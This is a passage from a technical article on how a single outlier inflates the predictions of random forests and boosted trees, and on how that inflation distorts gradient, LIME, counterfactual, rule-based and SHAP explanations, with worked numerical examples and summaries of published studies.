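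They also scored only the majority vote, so they missed any distortion too small to change the winning label. At a mislabelled point itself, about 63% of the trees have the point in their bootstrap sample and vote for the wrong label. If 80% of the remaining trees vote for the right label, that label gets about 29% of the total vote, although its true probability is 80%.

Further from the mislabelled point, the forest can still predict the right label even though the share of votes for it is badly off. Suppose half the trees isolate the point in a vertical strip and half in a horizontal one. Because of this one point, about 32% of the trees give the wrong label to an input that lies in the vertical strips but well outside the horizontal ones. The share of votes for the right label falls from 80% to about 55%. The classification is still correct, but a local explanation of the predicted probability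 would have to account for a drop of 25 percentage points. Regression has no vote, so even a small distortion changes the prediction.

For regression forests, Arnould and colleagues define the interpolation area as the part of the input space where the forest's prediction depends on only one training point. Averaging cannot reduce the noise there, so the area must shrink towards zero for the forest's average error to disappear as the training set grows.

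For a very large forest without the bootstrap, in which every possible cut has some chance of appearing, they prove that the expected volume of this area is at most about 1/n^(d−1) of the input space. n is the number of training points and d is the number of features. With 400 points, this limit is 0.25% for two features and less than 0.001% for three. With one feature, the limit is the whole space, as in the ten-point example without the bootstrap, where every tree is identical and the spike is 24 units high.

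Arnould and colleagues also prove that a simplified forest can fit every noisy training target exactly and still have an average error that goes to zero as the training set grows. Each tree in this forest splits the points at the median of a randomly chosen feature. But the error may fall very slowly. With two features, increasing the training set from about a thousand points to about a million lowers the noise part of their bound on the error by only 29%.

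The bootstrap leaves every training point out of some of the trees, so the interpolation area is empty, but the spike remains. In the ten-point example, the outlier still has a weight of 0.65 in the forest's prediction between 5.5 and 6.5, and the other points share the remaining 0.35.

In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) noted that Wyner and colleagues had given no theoretical basis for their account. They studied other methods that fit noisy training data exactly, and showed that such a method can approach the best classification rule on average. The two then disagree on only a tiny share of the input space. But if every label has some chance of being wrong, the inputs where they disagree become so widely scattered that, with enough data, every input has one close by. In regression, they argue, a method that fits noisy targets exactly can be right on average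 but generally cannot approach the right value everywhere at once.

With more data, an ordinary accuracy test may miss the spike. In the version of the example with 1,000 points, the highest part of the spike covers about 0.1% of the range, so 500 random test inputs would have about a 60% chance of all missing it. Requests for explanations are less random, because people are more likely to question a prediction that looks odd, as 21.4 at x = 5.6 does to anyone who knows the neighbouring cases. They may also ask about records in the training data, including the outlier itself, where the spike is highest.

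## What one outlier does to a boosted ensemble

In a random forest, the bootstrap keeps the outlier out of about a third of the trees, which limits the height of the spike. Boosting has no such limit. By default, XGBoost grows every tree on all the training points, and each tree fits the errors that the earlier trees left. An outlier has the largest error, so later trees keep correcting for it until the model nearly reproduces its value.

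### How the outlier's residual shrinks

Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, derive a formula for the value of a leaf that works for many loss functions. For squared error, the amount that a leaf adds to the prediction is

$$\eta\,\frac{\sum_{i\in\ell} r_i}{n_\ell+\lambda},$$

where the r_i are the residuals of the n_ℓ training points in leaf ℓ, η is the learning rate and λ is a penalty that shrinks leaf values towards zero. The default for λ is 1, and η is 0.3 as before. The penalty matters most in small leaves. It halves the value of a leaf with one point, but lowers that of a leaf with 100 points by only about 1%.

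If the outlier is alone in its leaf and has residual r, the tree adds 0.3 × r/2 = 0.15r, so 85% of the residual remains. The next tree removes 15% of what is left, and so on. The table shows the result for the ten-point example.

| Rounds with the outlier alone in its leaf | Residual at x = 6 | Prediction at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.1 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 25.6 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 29.1 |

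After 20 rounds, about 4% of the residual is left. The large bootstrap forest predicted 21.4 at x = 5.6, and the boosted model passes that value after six rounds. Each round removes the same percentage of the residual, so the number of rounds needed grows slowly with the size of the outlier. A residual of 22.1 falls below 1 after 20 rounds, and a residual of 221 does so after 34.

XGBoost can also grow each tree on a random subset of the training data, but this delays the spike more than it lowers it. Once the neighbouring points fit well, their residuals are close to zero, so a tree grown without the outlier adds almost nothing around x = 6 and so barely lowers the spike. In a forest, by contrast, a tree grown without the outlier predicts about 5 or 7 there and pulls the average down.

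### How the error spreads to other points

A stump (a tree with a single cut) cannot isolate the outlier in the ten-point example, because isolating it takes a cut on each side. The first three stumps from the earlier calculation (with λ = 0) raise the predictions for x = 6 to 10 from 7.9 to 11.1. The prediction at x = 7 goes from 0.9 too high to 4.1 too high, only because that point shares a leaf with the outlier.

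The fourth stump cuts at x = 6.5 and lowers the predictions to the right of the cut by 0.8. Its left leaf contains the outlier and the points from x = 1 to x = 5, and it raises all six predictions by 0.5. At x = 1, where the target is 1, the prediction goes from 4.7 to 5.2. Later stumps can undo this, but if training stops early, some of the error remains.

A training point in a boosted ensemble changes the predictions of the points in its leaf, and so their residuals. The new residuals change the values of all the leaves those points fall into in the next round. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call this a cascade in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*.

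A single training point can also change where the trees make their cuts. Brophy and colleagues used 22 datasets and four boosting programs to compare ways of estimating a training point's influence. One method removed each point in turn and retrained the model, while several others kept every cut fixed and estimated only how the leaf values would change. The rankings from retraining had little in common with those from any other method. When the researchers removed just the top-ranked point and retrained, the set of training points that shared leaves with a given test input changed noticeably, which means the trees had a different structure.

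On average, removing the two points ranked most influential by retraining changed the test input's loss less than removing only the top one. The effect of one point in a boosted model therefore depends heavily on which other points are present. These points had the most influence on particular predictions and were not necessarily outliers, but an outlier with a large residual can move a cut more than most points can.

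### Deep trees and stumps

With several features, the size of the trees determines the shape of the distortion. Suppose the training points form a ten-by-ten grid in features x₁ and x₂, and the target at (6, 6) is 24 too high. Trees deep enough to isolate each point confine nearly all of the error to the square around (6, 6), where the prediction is almost 24 too high.

A stump uses only one feature, so a sum of stumps has the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂). Such a model cannot raise the prediction at (6, 6) without also raising it at other points with x₁ = 6 or x₂ = 6. After many rounds, boosting approaches the best least-squares fit of this form. The outlier then raises the prediction by 4.6 in its own square and by 2.2 in the other 18 squares of its row and column, and lowers it by 0.2 everywhere else. The spike is much lower than with deep trees, but the outlier also affects inputs such as (6,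 1), which shares only one feature value with it.

The grid also limits the damage, because the nine other points in the outlier's row and the nine in its column keep the predictions in the strips lower. If no other training point shares the outlier's value of either feature, the stumps can fit the outlier exactly, for example by adding 12 along each strip. These strips are narrower, but they still run across the entire range of the other feature.

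Wyner and colleagues make a similar argument about classification. They imagine 20 training points spread over a square, no two in the same row or column, with five wrong labels. Cuts halfway between the points divide the square into 400 cells. A classifier that fits the wrong labels as locally as possible is wrong in five cells, or 1.25% of the square. Stumps that fit the same labels can be wrong wherever the row of one mislabelled point crosses the column of another, which gives 25 cells, or 6.25%. Twenty of those cells contain no training point. With more data and the same proportion of wrong labels, the local classifier's figure shrinks towards zero, while the figure for stumps stays at 6.25%.

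A single wrong label creates only one such crossing, at the mislabelled point. As in a forest, the score can change along the point's two strips while the predicted class stays correct.

Stumps also did worse in a simulation that should have suited them. Wyner and colleagues used 400 training points with five features. The best rule depended only on whether x₁ + x₂ was above 1, so it was a sum of single-feature effects. After 250 rounds of AdaBoost, stumps disagreed with the best rule on 141 of 1,000 test points, while trees with up to 256 leaves disagreed on 116. The stumps began to get worse after about 25 rounds. These counts come from one run, but repeated runs showed the same overall pattern.

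### AdaBoost with many rounds

AdaBoost concentrates on errors by changing the weights of the training points. If the current tree has a weighted error rate of e, AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each point the tree misclassifies by (1 − e)/e, which is 4 when e is 20%. The final classifier is a weighted vote of all the trees. A mislabelled point gains weight until enough trees reproduce its wrong label, so the damage could grow with every round.

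By contrast, more rounds eventually made AdaBoost more accurate in the 20-feature test of Wyner and colleagues, where 1,000 of the 5,000 training labels were wrong. Its error rate on 10,000 random test points peaked at 14.3% after nine rounds, then fell to 1.75% after 100 and 0.08% after 1,000, although the model still reproduced every wrong training label.

To explain this, they split the 1,000 trees into ten consecutive blocks of 100. Each block, used alone as a classifier, reproduced all the training labels. The blocks made different errors around the mislabelled points, so adding them together cancelled many of these errors, much as averaging does in a forest. In the five-feature simulation, the errors of such blocks had an average correlation of 0.49 for AdaBoost and 0.81 for a random forest, so combining blocks could cancel more of AdaBoost's errors.

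They also tested 1,000 inputs that each lay only 0.1 from a mislabelled point. The nearest-neighbour rule got all of them wrong. AdaBoost was wrong much more often on these inputs than on random ones, but its error rate on them kept falling as rounds were added, even after its error on random inputs was practically zero. This suggests that extra rounds can shrink the region that a mislabelled point affects.

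It applies less to regression, where a boosted model reproduces the size of an error as well as its direction. Even in classification, AdaBoost can choose the right class with badly wrong confidence. Wyner and colleagues cite earlier examples in which the class probabilities implied by its scores moved towards 0 and 1.

Li and Bradic (2015), in *Boosting in the presence of outliers*, are less optimistic about AdaBoost. They attribute its sensitivity to its weights having no upper limit, so it refits extreme points repeatedly. They also cite a dataset constructed by Long and Servedio on which random label noise makes boosting with the usual convex losses fail. Tree size probably explains part of the disagreement, since large trees, unlike simpler classifiers, can fit a wrong label inside a small box.

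As a remedy, Li and Bradic propose a loss under which a point's weight falls back towards zero when the model is very wrong about it, so the algorithm can stop fitting that point. Robust losses for regression use the same idea.

### How the loss limits the pull

The slope of the loss determines how strongly a point influences the next tree, and the table compares this slope for three losses. Pseudo-Huber is a smooth version of the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Tukey's bisquare is a bounded loss that stops increasing once the error exceeds a cutoff, here 4.685 times the typical error size. In the table, that size is 1.

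| Residual | Pull, quadratic loss | Pull, Pseudo-Huber loss | Pull, bisquare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| 22 | 22 | 1.00 | 0 |

With the Pseudo-Huber loss, the outlier has no more influence than a point with a moderate error, but it keeps that influence in every boosting round. The bisquare loss gives it no influence while its residual is beyond the cutoff.

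*Robust Boosting for Regression Problems* (Ju and Salibián-Barrera, 2020) explains that a bounded loss needs a good starting point. If the model starts from a constant, many ordinary points may lie beyond the cutoff along with the outliers. Points beyond the cutoff have no influence on the fit, so the model may never learn to fit them. The paper's method, RRBoost, starts from a small tree that minimises absolute errors, then boosts in two stages. The first minimises a robust measure of the spread of the residuals, and the second uses that spread to set the cutoff of a bisquare loss.

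Aragón Mladosich and Croux adapted this two-stage method to XGBoost and called the result MM-XGBoost. They compared it with other losses in simulations with 700 training points and 300 clean test points. Every model used stumps, 100 rounds, a learning rate of 0.3 and λ = 1, and started from the median of the targets. The setting shown here had ten features, a nonlinear target and ordinary noise with a standard deviation of 1. In each run, they altered 35 of the training points (5%). The figures are root mean squared errors on the test points, averaged over 100 runs.

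| Method | Clean data | Vertical outliers | Good leverage points | Bad leverage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, quadratic loss | 1.27 | 1.96 | 2.23 | 2.58 |
| XGBoost, Pseudo-Huber loss | 1.28 | 1.29 | 4.91 | 5.45 |
| First stage of MM-XGBoost alone | 1.57 | 1.58 | 1.54 | 1.56 |
| MM-XGBoost | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.29 |

Vertical outliers raised the error of standard XGBoost by about half on average, but the increase varied widely between runs. The simulation drew the shifts in the targets from a distribution with very heavy tails. Half of these shifts are smaller than 1, while about one in 38 is larger than 24. A run therefore had on average about one outlier as far off as the one in the ten-point example, and many that were barely noticeable.

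XGBoost's built-in Pseudo-Huber loss almost removed the effect of vertical outliers, but with leverage points it did about twice as badly as the quadratic loss. This may be because XGBoost by default requires the second derivatives of the loss at the points in a leaf to add up to at least 1. Each point contributes 1 under the quadratic loss, but a point with a residual of 22 contributes about 0.0001 under the Pseudo-Huber loss, so even 35 such points could not form a leaf of their own. They would have to share a leaf with ordinary points and would distort its value. This would matter less under the bisquare loss, because points beyond the cutoff do not affect the leaf's value.

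With a different target function, MM-XGBoost had a higher error on clean data than standard XGBoost (1.81 against 1.59), and the Pseudo-Huber loss did slightly better than the quadratic loss when there were bad leverage points (2.45 against 2.57). Aragón Mladosich and Croux also report that in exploratory tests LightGBM, another popular boosting program, was considerably more vulnerable to outliers than XGBoost, even with robust losses. They suggest that the way LightGBM groups feature values before choosing cuts may be responsible.

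Ju and Salibián-Barrera found that a Huber-type loss can also fail with vertical outliers if there are enough of them. In one setting with 300 training points, they shifted some of the targets upwards by about 20 times the noise. With 20% outliers, the error rose from 1.00 to 3.53 for the quadratic loss and from 1.01 to 3.49 for a Huber loss, but only from 1.01 to 1.09 for RRBoost. With 10% outliers, the error for the Huber loss was 1.86. The Huber method set its cutoff at the 90th percentile of the residuals. When a fifth of the points are outliers, that percentile falls among the outliers, and the loss treats many of them as ordinary points.

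Both sets of simulations measured accuracy with many outliers present, and neither tested local explanations or the effect of a single outlier. The nearest evidence on explanations concerns global importance, which ranks features by how much the model's overall accuracy depends on them. In the same setting, Ju and Salibián-Barrera counted how many of the five features that determined the target ranked in the top five of ten. On clean data, every method found all five. With 20% outliers, boosting with the quadratic loss found on average 31% of these features, fewer than the 50% expected from a random ranking, while RRBoost still found all five.

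## Gradients, LIME, counterfactuals and rules near a jump

Baehrens and colleagues, who defined gradient explanations, also examined how outliers affect them. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, a smooth model, on artificial data containing two outliers and plotted the gradients of its predicted probability. Each outlier distorted the model around it, so the gradients nearby reflected the distorted model instead of the true pattern. The size of the affected region depended on the kernel width, which sets how far each training point's influence reaches.

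They also noted that the gradients are more sensitive to a nearby outlier than the predictions are. They showed this in plots but did not measure it. A short calculation explains the effect. If the outlier adds a bell-shaped bump of height A and width w to the response, the prediction error is at most A, but the slope error reaches about 0.61A/w at a distance w from the outlier. Halving the width at the same height therefore doubles the maximum slope error. With A = 15.6 and w = 0.5, the slope is wrong by up to 19, while the true slope in the ten-point example is 1. The slope error is zero at the top of the bump, where the prediction error is largest, so the gradient can look reasonable there.

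To remedy this, they average the gradients over a box centred on the input. If the box covers the whole bump, the upward slopes on one side cancel the downward slopes on the other.

### What carries over to a forest

A forest has the same problem around an outlier, but it appears as jumps in the predictions. The table gives the predictions of the large bootstrap forest in the ten-point example, and the rest of this section uses that forest.

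| Values of x | Prediction with the outlier | Prediction from clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| 4.5 to 5 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| 5 to 5.5 | 11.0 | 5.2 |
| 5.5 to 6 | 21.4 | 5.8 |
| 6 to 6.5 | 21.8 | 6.2 |
| 6.5 to 7 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 7 to 7.5 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| 7.5 to 8 | 8.3 | 7.8 |

The averaging remedy does not carry over directly, because averaging a forest's zero gradients gives zero. For a smooth model with one feature, however, the average slope between x − h and x + h equals

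$$\frac{f(x+h)-f(x-h)}{2h},$$

and this ratio also works for a forest, because it adds up the jumps in between. At x = 5.6 it is 10.8 for h = 0.5, 2.9 for h = 1 and 1.1 for h = 2. It gets close to the true slope of 1 only when the window covers most of the spike on both sides, and by then it covers nearly half the range of the data.

Baehrens and colleagues proposed a second method for models without usable gradients. They labelled many points with the model, fitted a smooth kernel classifier to those labels, and took the gradient of that classifier. They used the method on a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose output also changes in steps, so it could work for a forest. The kernel width is again hard to choose. In a test on a model that was almost flat away from its class boundaries, the width that best reproduced the model's labels gave zero gradients inside each class. A larger width gave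 gradients that pointed towards the boundary, and a still larger one made some of them point the wrong way.

### Finite steps

*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) recommends replacing derivatives with forward marginal effects for tree-based models. A forward marginal effect is the change in the prediction, f(x + h) − f(x), for a step h that the user chooses. A large enough step usually crosses a threshold, so the effect is usually not zero. Here are the effects at x = 5.6, divided by h so they can be compared with a slope.

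| Size of the step | Moving left | Moving right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 52 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 14.7 | −8.8 |
| 2 | 8.8 | −6.5 |

A forest trained on clean data would give values between 0.8 and 1.2 for every step of 0.5 or more, in either direction. With the outlier, even the sign depends on which step and direction the user chooses.

*fmeffects* (2023), which describes an R package for these effects, advises choosing the step from the context, such as a realistic change in a patient's weight. When there is no context, it suggests a step of one unit or a measure of spread such as the standard deviation. It also warns that users may misread the result as a linear effect, and offers a check that compares the model's predictions along the step with a straight line between the two ends. A score of 1 means the line fits perfectly, and a negative score means a constant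 would fit better.

For the step from 5.6 to 6.6, the score is about −1.9, which is low enough to show that −8.8 should not be read as a slope. On clean data, the same step would still score only about 0.3, because the forest's predictions change in steps there too. A low score alone therefore does not show that there is an outlier.

### The slope that LIME fits

LIME avoids single steps by fitting a line to many sampled points, but a jump still has a large effect on that line. Suppose LIME samples evenly from a window that reaches a distance h to each side of a jump of size Δ, and weights the points equally. Let u be the distance from the centre. The least-squares slope is the covariance of u and the prediction, divided by the variance of u. The variance of an even spread from −h to h is h²/3. The prediction is higher by Δ in the right half of the window only, so the covariance is

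$$\frac{\Delta}{2h}\int_0^h u\,du=\frac{\Delta h}{4},$$

and the slope is

$$\frac{\Delta h/4}{h^2/3}=\frac{3\Delta}{4h}.$$

If the jump lies a distance s from the centre, the slope is 1 − s²/h² times what it would be for a jump at the centre. The effects of several jumps add up.

In the ten-point example, the outlier adds a jump of 9.8 at x = 5.5. With h = 0.25, this jump adds about 29 to LIME's slope, and the forest's ordinary jump at the same place adds 1.8. LIME would therefore give a slope of about 31 where the true slope is 1. At x = 5.75, the same window covers exactly one cell, so LIME would give a slope of 0.

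The next table shows how the fitted slope depends on the window at two inputs on opposite sides of the spike. The forest predicts nearly equal values for them, 21.4 and 21.8.

| Half-width h | Slope at x = 5.6 | Slope at x = 6.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 26.3 | −23.3 |
| 0.5 | 15.3 | −13.1 |
| 1 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| 2 | 2.7 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

A wider window brings both slopes closer to 1, but it also covers more of the range. With h = 4, the window around x = 5.6 runs from 1.6 to 9.6, so its slope comes close to summarizing the whole model. No window here is both narrow enough to be local and wide enough to give a slope near 1. LIME usually reduces the weight of points gradually with distance instead of cutting them off at a fixed boundary, but the same trade-off remains.

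### When LIME sorts features into bins

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the standard version of LIME for tables, which by default divides each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. For each sample, LIME picks a bin at random for every feature and draws a value from that bin. It then fits a linear model using only yes-or-no features, each recording whether the sample is in the same bin as the input, so the model does not fit a slope to the feature values. Samples that share more bins with the input get more weight.

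When the weights are nearly equal, they show that the coefficient of feature j approaches

$$\beta_j=\frac{p}{p-1}\Bigl(\mathbb E[f(x)\mid b_j=b_j^*]-\mathbb E[f(x)]\Bigr),$$

where p is the number of bins, b_j is the sample's bin and b*_j is the input's bin. This is the average prediction in the input's bin minus the average in the other bins. An earlier paper by the same pair, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), points out that binning loses the obvious link between LIME and the gradient.

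In the ten-point example, the quartiles are 3.25, 5.5 and 7.75. If LIME samples evenly within each bin, the coefficients near the outlier are as follows.

| Bin | Coefficient with the outlier | Coefficient from clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25 to 5.5 | −2.6 | −1.5 |
| 5.5 to 7.75 | 9.6 | 1.5 |

Every input between 5.5 and 7.75 gets the coefficient 9.6, even x = 7.7, where the outlier raises the forest's prediction by only 0.5. Binning makes explanations more stable within a bin, but it also spreads the outlier's effect on explanations to inputs whose predictions the outlier barely changes. At a bin edge the explanation can change completely, as it does here between x = 5.4 and x = 5.6. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that such edges could explain some of the instability others have observed in LIME.

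In this example, a bin edge happens to fall at the forest's largest jump. But the bin edges depend on the quartiles, while the jumps depend on the trees, so a LIME explanation can change even if the model's prediction doesn't.

Bins can also hide an important feature. If the model is a straight line, the data are evenly spread and the number of bins is odd, an input in the middle bin gets a coefficient of about zero however steep the line is. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this in an example with ten features, where going from four bins to five removed nearly the whole explanation. On a wine dataset, changing how quickly the weights fall off also reversed the sign of one coefficient. They recommend keeping the weights fairly even, as the default does, and using more bins or none if the exact value of the input matters.

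### LIME's own sampling noise

All the slopes and coefficients so far are for an unlimited number of samples. Because LIME draws its samples at random, two runs on the same input and model can give different answers. This noise is separate from the effect of a jump, and more samples reduce it. For a window centred on a single jump, the standard error of the slope is about 0.37/√n times the slope, where n is the number of samples. That is about 4% with 100 samples and 0.5% with 5,000, the default. The slope of 31 at x = 5.5 is therefore not due to sampling noise, and a user who reruns LIME to check it will get nearly the same number each time.

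With more features, the noise can be large enough to change which features LIME selects. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, tested this on artificial data with eight features. A known decision tree divided the inputs into six regions, and in each region a different set of three features was supposed to matter. They trained a random forest and a gradient-boosted model, chose one input from each region, and ran LIME 100 times on each input. The top three features sometimes differed between runs on the same input.

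The width of the sampling region also affected LIME's results. At the default width, LIME mostly selected the three features that the known tree used to divide the regions, and in several regions these masked the features that mattered locally. When Zhang and colleagues made the width ten times smaller for one of the inputs, LIME selected the three local features, though for the boosted model one of the dividing features still appeared. The default result describes a larger neighbourhood, and it is not simply wrong, since crossing into another region does change how the model behaves.

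Zhang and colleagues also trained a forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. For each of two defendants, LIME consistently selected the same features across 50 runs. This agreement shows only that the sampling noise was small. Zhang and colleagues took it as a reason to trust the explanations, but the runs would agree just as well for an input inside a spike.

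### A stability theorem and its assumption

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that a version of LIME without bins is stable. Their version, C-LIME, draws points from a normal distribution centred on the input, with standard deviation σ for each feature, and fits an unweighted linear model. With unlimited samples, the coefficient of feature i is

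$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(a_i,f(a))}{\sigma^2},$$

where a is a random point from that distribution. They show that this equals the average gradient at such points, which is what another method, SmoothGrad, computes. If the gradient of the model is never larger than G, they then prove that moving the input by a distance δ changes the explanation by at most

$$\frac{G}{2\sigma}\,\delta.$$

The constant is too small by a factor of two, because the proof leaves out a 2 when it converts between two measures of the distance between distributions. For example, the gradient of f(x) = |x| never exceeds 1 in size, but its C-LIME slope around x = 0 changes at a rate of about 0.8/σ, above the claimed limit of 0.5/σ. A bound of Gδ/σ is safe. The general conclusion still holds that, for smooth models, smaller gradients and wider sampling both make the explanation more stable.

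Neither the paper's proof that SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree nor its stability bound applies to tree ensembles. The proof's only stated condition is that gradients exist almost everywhere and have a finite average. Forests meet it, but the proof also relies on the response having no jumps. SmoothGrad gives 0 for every forest, even near a jump, where C-LIME gives a nonzero slope. For the stability bound, setting G to zero would imply that the explanation never changes, and treating a jump as an infinitely steep slope makes the bound infinite.

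C-LIME can still be stable on a forest, for a different reason. Near a single jump of size Δ at a distance s from the input, its slope is

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sigma}\right),$$

where φ is the standard normal density. This changes smoothly as the input moves, at a rate of at most 0.24Δ/σ². For the jump of 9.8 that the outlier adds, the slope peaks at 15.7 with σ = 0.25, and moving the input by 0.1 can change it by up to 3.8. With σ = 1 the peak is 3.9, and the same move changes it by at most 0.24. The sampling removes the sudden changes from the explanation, but the outlier's contribution remains.

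Agarwal and colleagues tested only small neural networks with smooth outputs. On all three datasets, C-LIME and SmoothGrad gave similar explanations with about 100 samples, far fewer than their theory required. The two methods would not agree like this on a forest, however many samples were used.

### Counterfactuals that land in a spike

A counterfactual explanation doesn't use a slope, but the search for the nearest input with a different outcome can end at a spike. Suppose a lender uses the ten-point forest and approves applicants whose predicted value is above 15. On the true line, nobody with x between 1 and 10 qualifies, but the forest approves those between 5.5 and 6.5. An applicant at x = 5 would learn that raising x to just over 5.5 is enough, and one at x = 9 would learn to lower it to just under 6.5. If the lender corrected the typing error and retrained the forest, neither change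 would get the applicant approved.

Dutta and colleagues measured how often something like this happens. They trained XGBoost models on a German credit dataset, generated counterfactuals, removed one training point and retrained. They then measured validity, the share of counterfactuals that still gave the desired outcome. It was about 73% for two methods that look for the closest counterfactual, 84% for a method that stays near the training data, and 92.5% for one that picks the nearest training point with the desired outcome. The removed points were not necessarily outliers, so the figures show how fragile these counterfactuals are in general.

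To find sturdier counterfactuals, they define the stability of an input x as

$$R(x)=\operatorname{mean}\bigl(M(x')\bigr)-\operatorname{sd}\bigl(M(x')\bigr),$$

where M is the predicted probability of the desired outcome and x′ stands for 1,000 random points around x. They scale every feature to run from 0 to 1 and give the random points a standard deviation of 0.1. A counterfactual passes the test if R(x) is at least a threshold τ, which the user sets for each dataset.

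The test can reject a counterfactual inside a spike if the random points extend beyond the spike. In the ten-point forest, a standard deviation of 0.1 on the scaled feature corresponds to 0.9 on the original one. At x = 6, the mean of the nearby predictions is 14.8 and their standard deviation is 6.2, so R is 8.6, below the lender's cut-off of 15. If the random points had a standard deviation ten times smaller, nearly all of them would fall inside the spike, R would be about 21.4, and the counterfactual would pass.

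Dutta and colleagues also prove a guarantee for training points that pass the test. The probability that a retrained model reverses the outcome is at most

$$\frac{V^2}{V^2+(\tau-0.5)^2}.$$

V is an upper limit on the standard deviation of the predicted probability at a training point across retrained models. With τ = 0.7 and V = 0.1, the probability is at most 20%. The guarantee assumes that the average prediction of the retrained models is higher than R(x), and that V is small at every training point. An outlier could break the second assumption, because the prediction at its position may change a lot when it is left out of the training data.

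Their algorithm, RobX, starts from any counterfactual and moves it towards nearby training points that pass the test, stopping when the counterfactual passes too. They tested it on the HELOC credit dataset with a larger change, training one model on half of the training data and another on the other half. They measured distance as the sum of the changes to all the scaled features.

| Starting method | Validity | Validity with RobX | Distance | Distance with RobX |
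|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Tweaking (closest) | 18.7% | 100% | 0.19 | 1.55 |
| FOCUS (closest) | 29.5% | 100% | 0.21 | 1.52 |
| Nearest training point | 35.1% | 100% | 0.96 | 1.61 |
| FACE (near the data) | 89.4% | 100% | 2.86 | 2.30 |

The paper calls the increase in distance slight for the first three methods, but the distance grows seven- or eightfold for the first two. An applicant would have to change far more to get a recommendation that lasts. A simpler alternative was to make FOCUS aim for a predicted probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5. This gave 92% validity at a distance of 0.59, but the counterfactuals looked less like real applicants.

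### When only the random seed changes

Retraining a random forest on the same data can invalidate a counterfactual, because the trees depend on random draws. In *Don't Explain Noise*, Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022) trained forests of 100 shallow trees on eight datasets and computed the exact nearest counterfactual for inputs outside the training data. They then retrained each forest on the same data. On average, 92% of the counterfactuals remained valid on the Compas dataset and 80% on a phishing dataset, but only 35% did on German Credit and 17% on Spambase, a set of emails with 57 continuous features.

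Adding trees does not solve the problem of counterfactuals failing after retraining. The nearest counterfactual usually lies where just over half the trees vote for the desired outcome, because the search stops as soon as it has a majority. If each tree in a retrained forest of N trees votes for that outcome with probability p, the number of votes for it follows a binomial distribution with mean Np. When p is one half, the retrained forest is about as likely to reject the counterfactual as to accept it, whatever N is. Forests of 400 trees gave essentially the same results as forests of 100.

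Validity can fall well below 50% because the search looks for any nearby input with a majority vote. Some inputs have a majority only by chance, because of which trees were drawn, and the search tends to find them, especially when there are many features to change. This probably explains the result on Spambase. Forel and colleagues describe such counterfactuals as noise.

Their remedy is to require a larger majority. By the binomial formula, a forest of 100 trees needs a vote of about 57% for a counterfactual to have a 90% chance of surviving. This requirement gave robust counterfactuals on seven of the eight datasets with only a small increase in distance. On Spambase, adding a safety margin worked, but RobX, which they tried only there, did not. Keeping counterfactuals close to the training data did not reliably help either.

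Requiring a larger majority protects against an unlucky seed, but not against an outlier. In a forest of fully grown trees, the wrong label gets at least about 63% of the vote at a mislabelled point, so a counterfactual there would meet this requirement. It would also remain valid after retraining with a new seed, because the new forest would have the same spike. The shallow trees in these experiments would rarely isolate a single point, so the results are weak evidence about this case.

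### Rules

A rule shows a spike more clearly than a slope does. For the lender's forest, the exact rule for the approval at x = 5.6 is "x is between 5.5 and 6.5". The narrow interval is a warning, because an applicant may wonder why 6.4 qualifies and 6.6 does not. A rule limited to LIME's quartile bins loses this warning. Only 44% of the bin from 5.5 to 7.75 has a prediction above 15, so being in that bin does not guarantee approval.

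With several features, many different rules can be correct for the same input, and a method that searches for them at random may return a different one each time. Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, tested Anchors on random forests trained on three datasets. They took 100 test inputs from each dataset and made 50 copies of every input, with changes too small to affect the prediction. Anchors returned an average of 10 different rules per input on Compas, about 7 on a health survey and 14 on a dataset about employees leaving their jobs.

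Much of this variation came from Anchors itself. On Compas, it returned an average of 7 different rules when Amoukou and Brunel ran it repeatedly on the same input and forest, so those differences must come from its random search. The altered copies raised the average to 10, so changes to the input can explain at most the 3 additional rules.

Sufficient Rules, the method the paper proposes, returned between 1.1 and 1.5 rules per input in the same test. It builds each rule from the cells of a random forest and merges neighbouring cells where the prediction stays nearly the same with high probability. Two inputs in the same cell therefore get the same rule, apart from ties. This removes most of the search noise, but the rules still follow the forest's thresholds, including any that an outlier has created.

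## Shapley values near an outlier

SHAP does not use a neighbourhood around the input, so the user does not have to choose a window width. The ten-point example has only one feature, so the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction over the background data. With the ten training inputs as background data, the large bootstrap forest predicts about 7.9 on average. The SHAP value of x rises from 3.1 at x = 5.4 to 13.5 at x = 5.6 because the prediction jumps at 5.5. It stays at 13.5 up to x = 6.

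The outlier also affects SHAP values away from the spike, because it raises the average prediction from 5.5 to 7.9. At x = 7.8, it raises the forest's prediction from 7.8 to 8.3 but lowers the SHAP value from 2.3 to 0.4. The effect is this large because the outlier is one of only ten background points. With 1,000 points, it would raise the average by about 0.02.

With one feature, the SHAP value jumps exactly where the prediction does, and by the same amount. With two or more features, it can also jump where the prediction stays the same. An outlier can then give a large attribution to a feature unrelated to the target.

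### Two ways to treat an unknown feature

With two features, x₁ and x₂, the Shapley formula for x₁ reduces to

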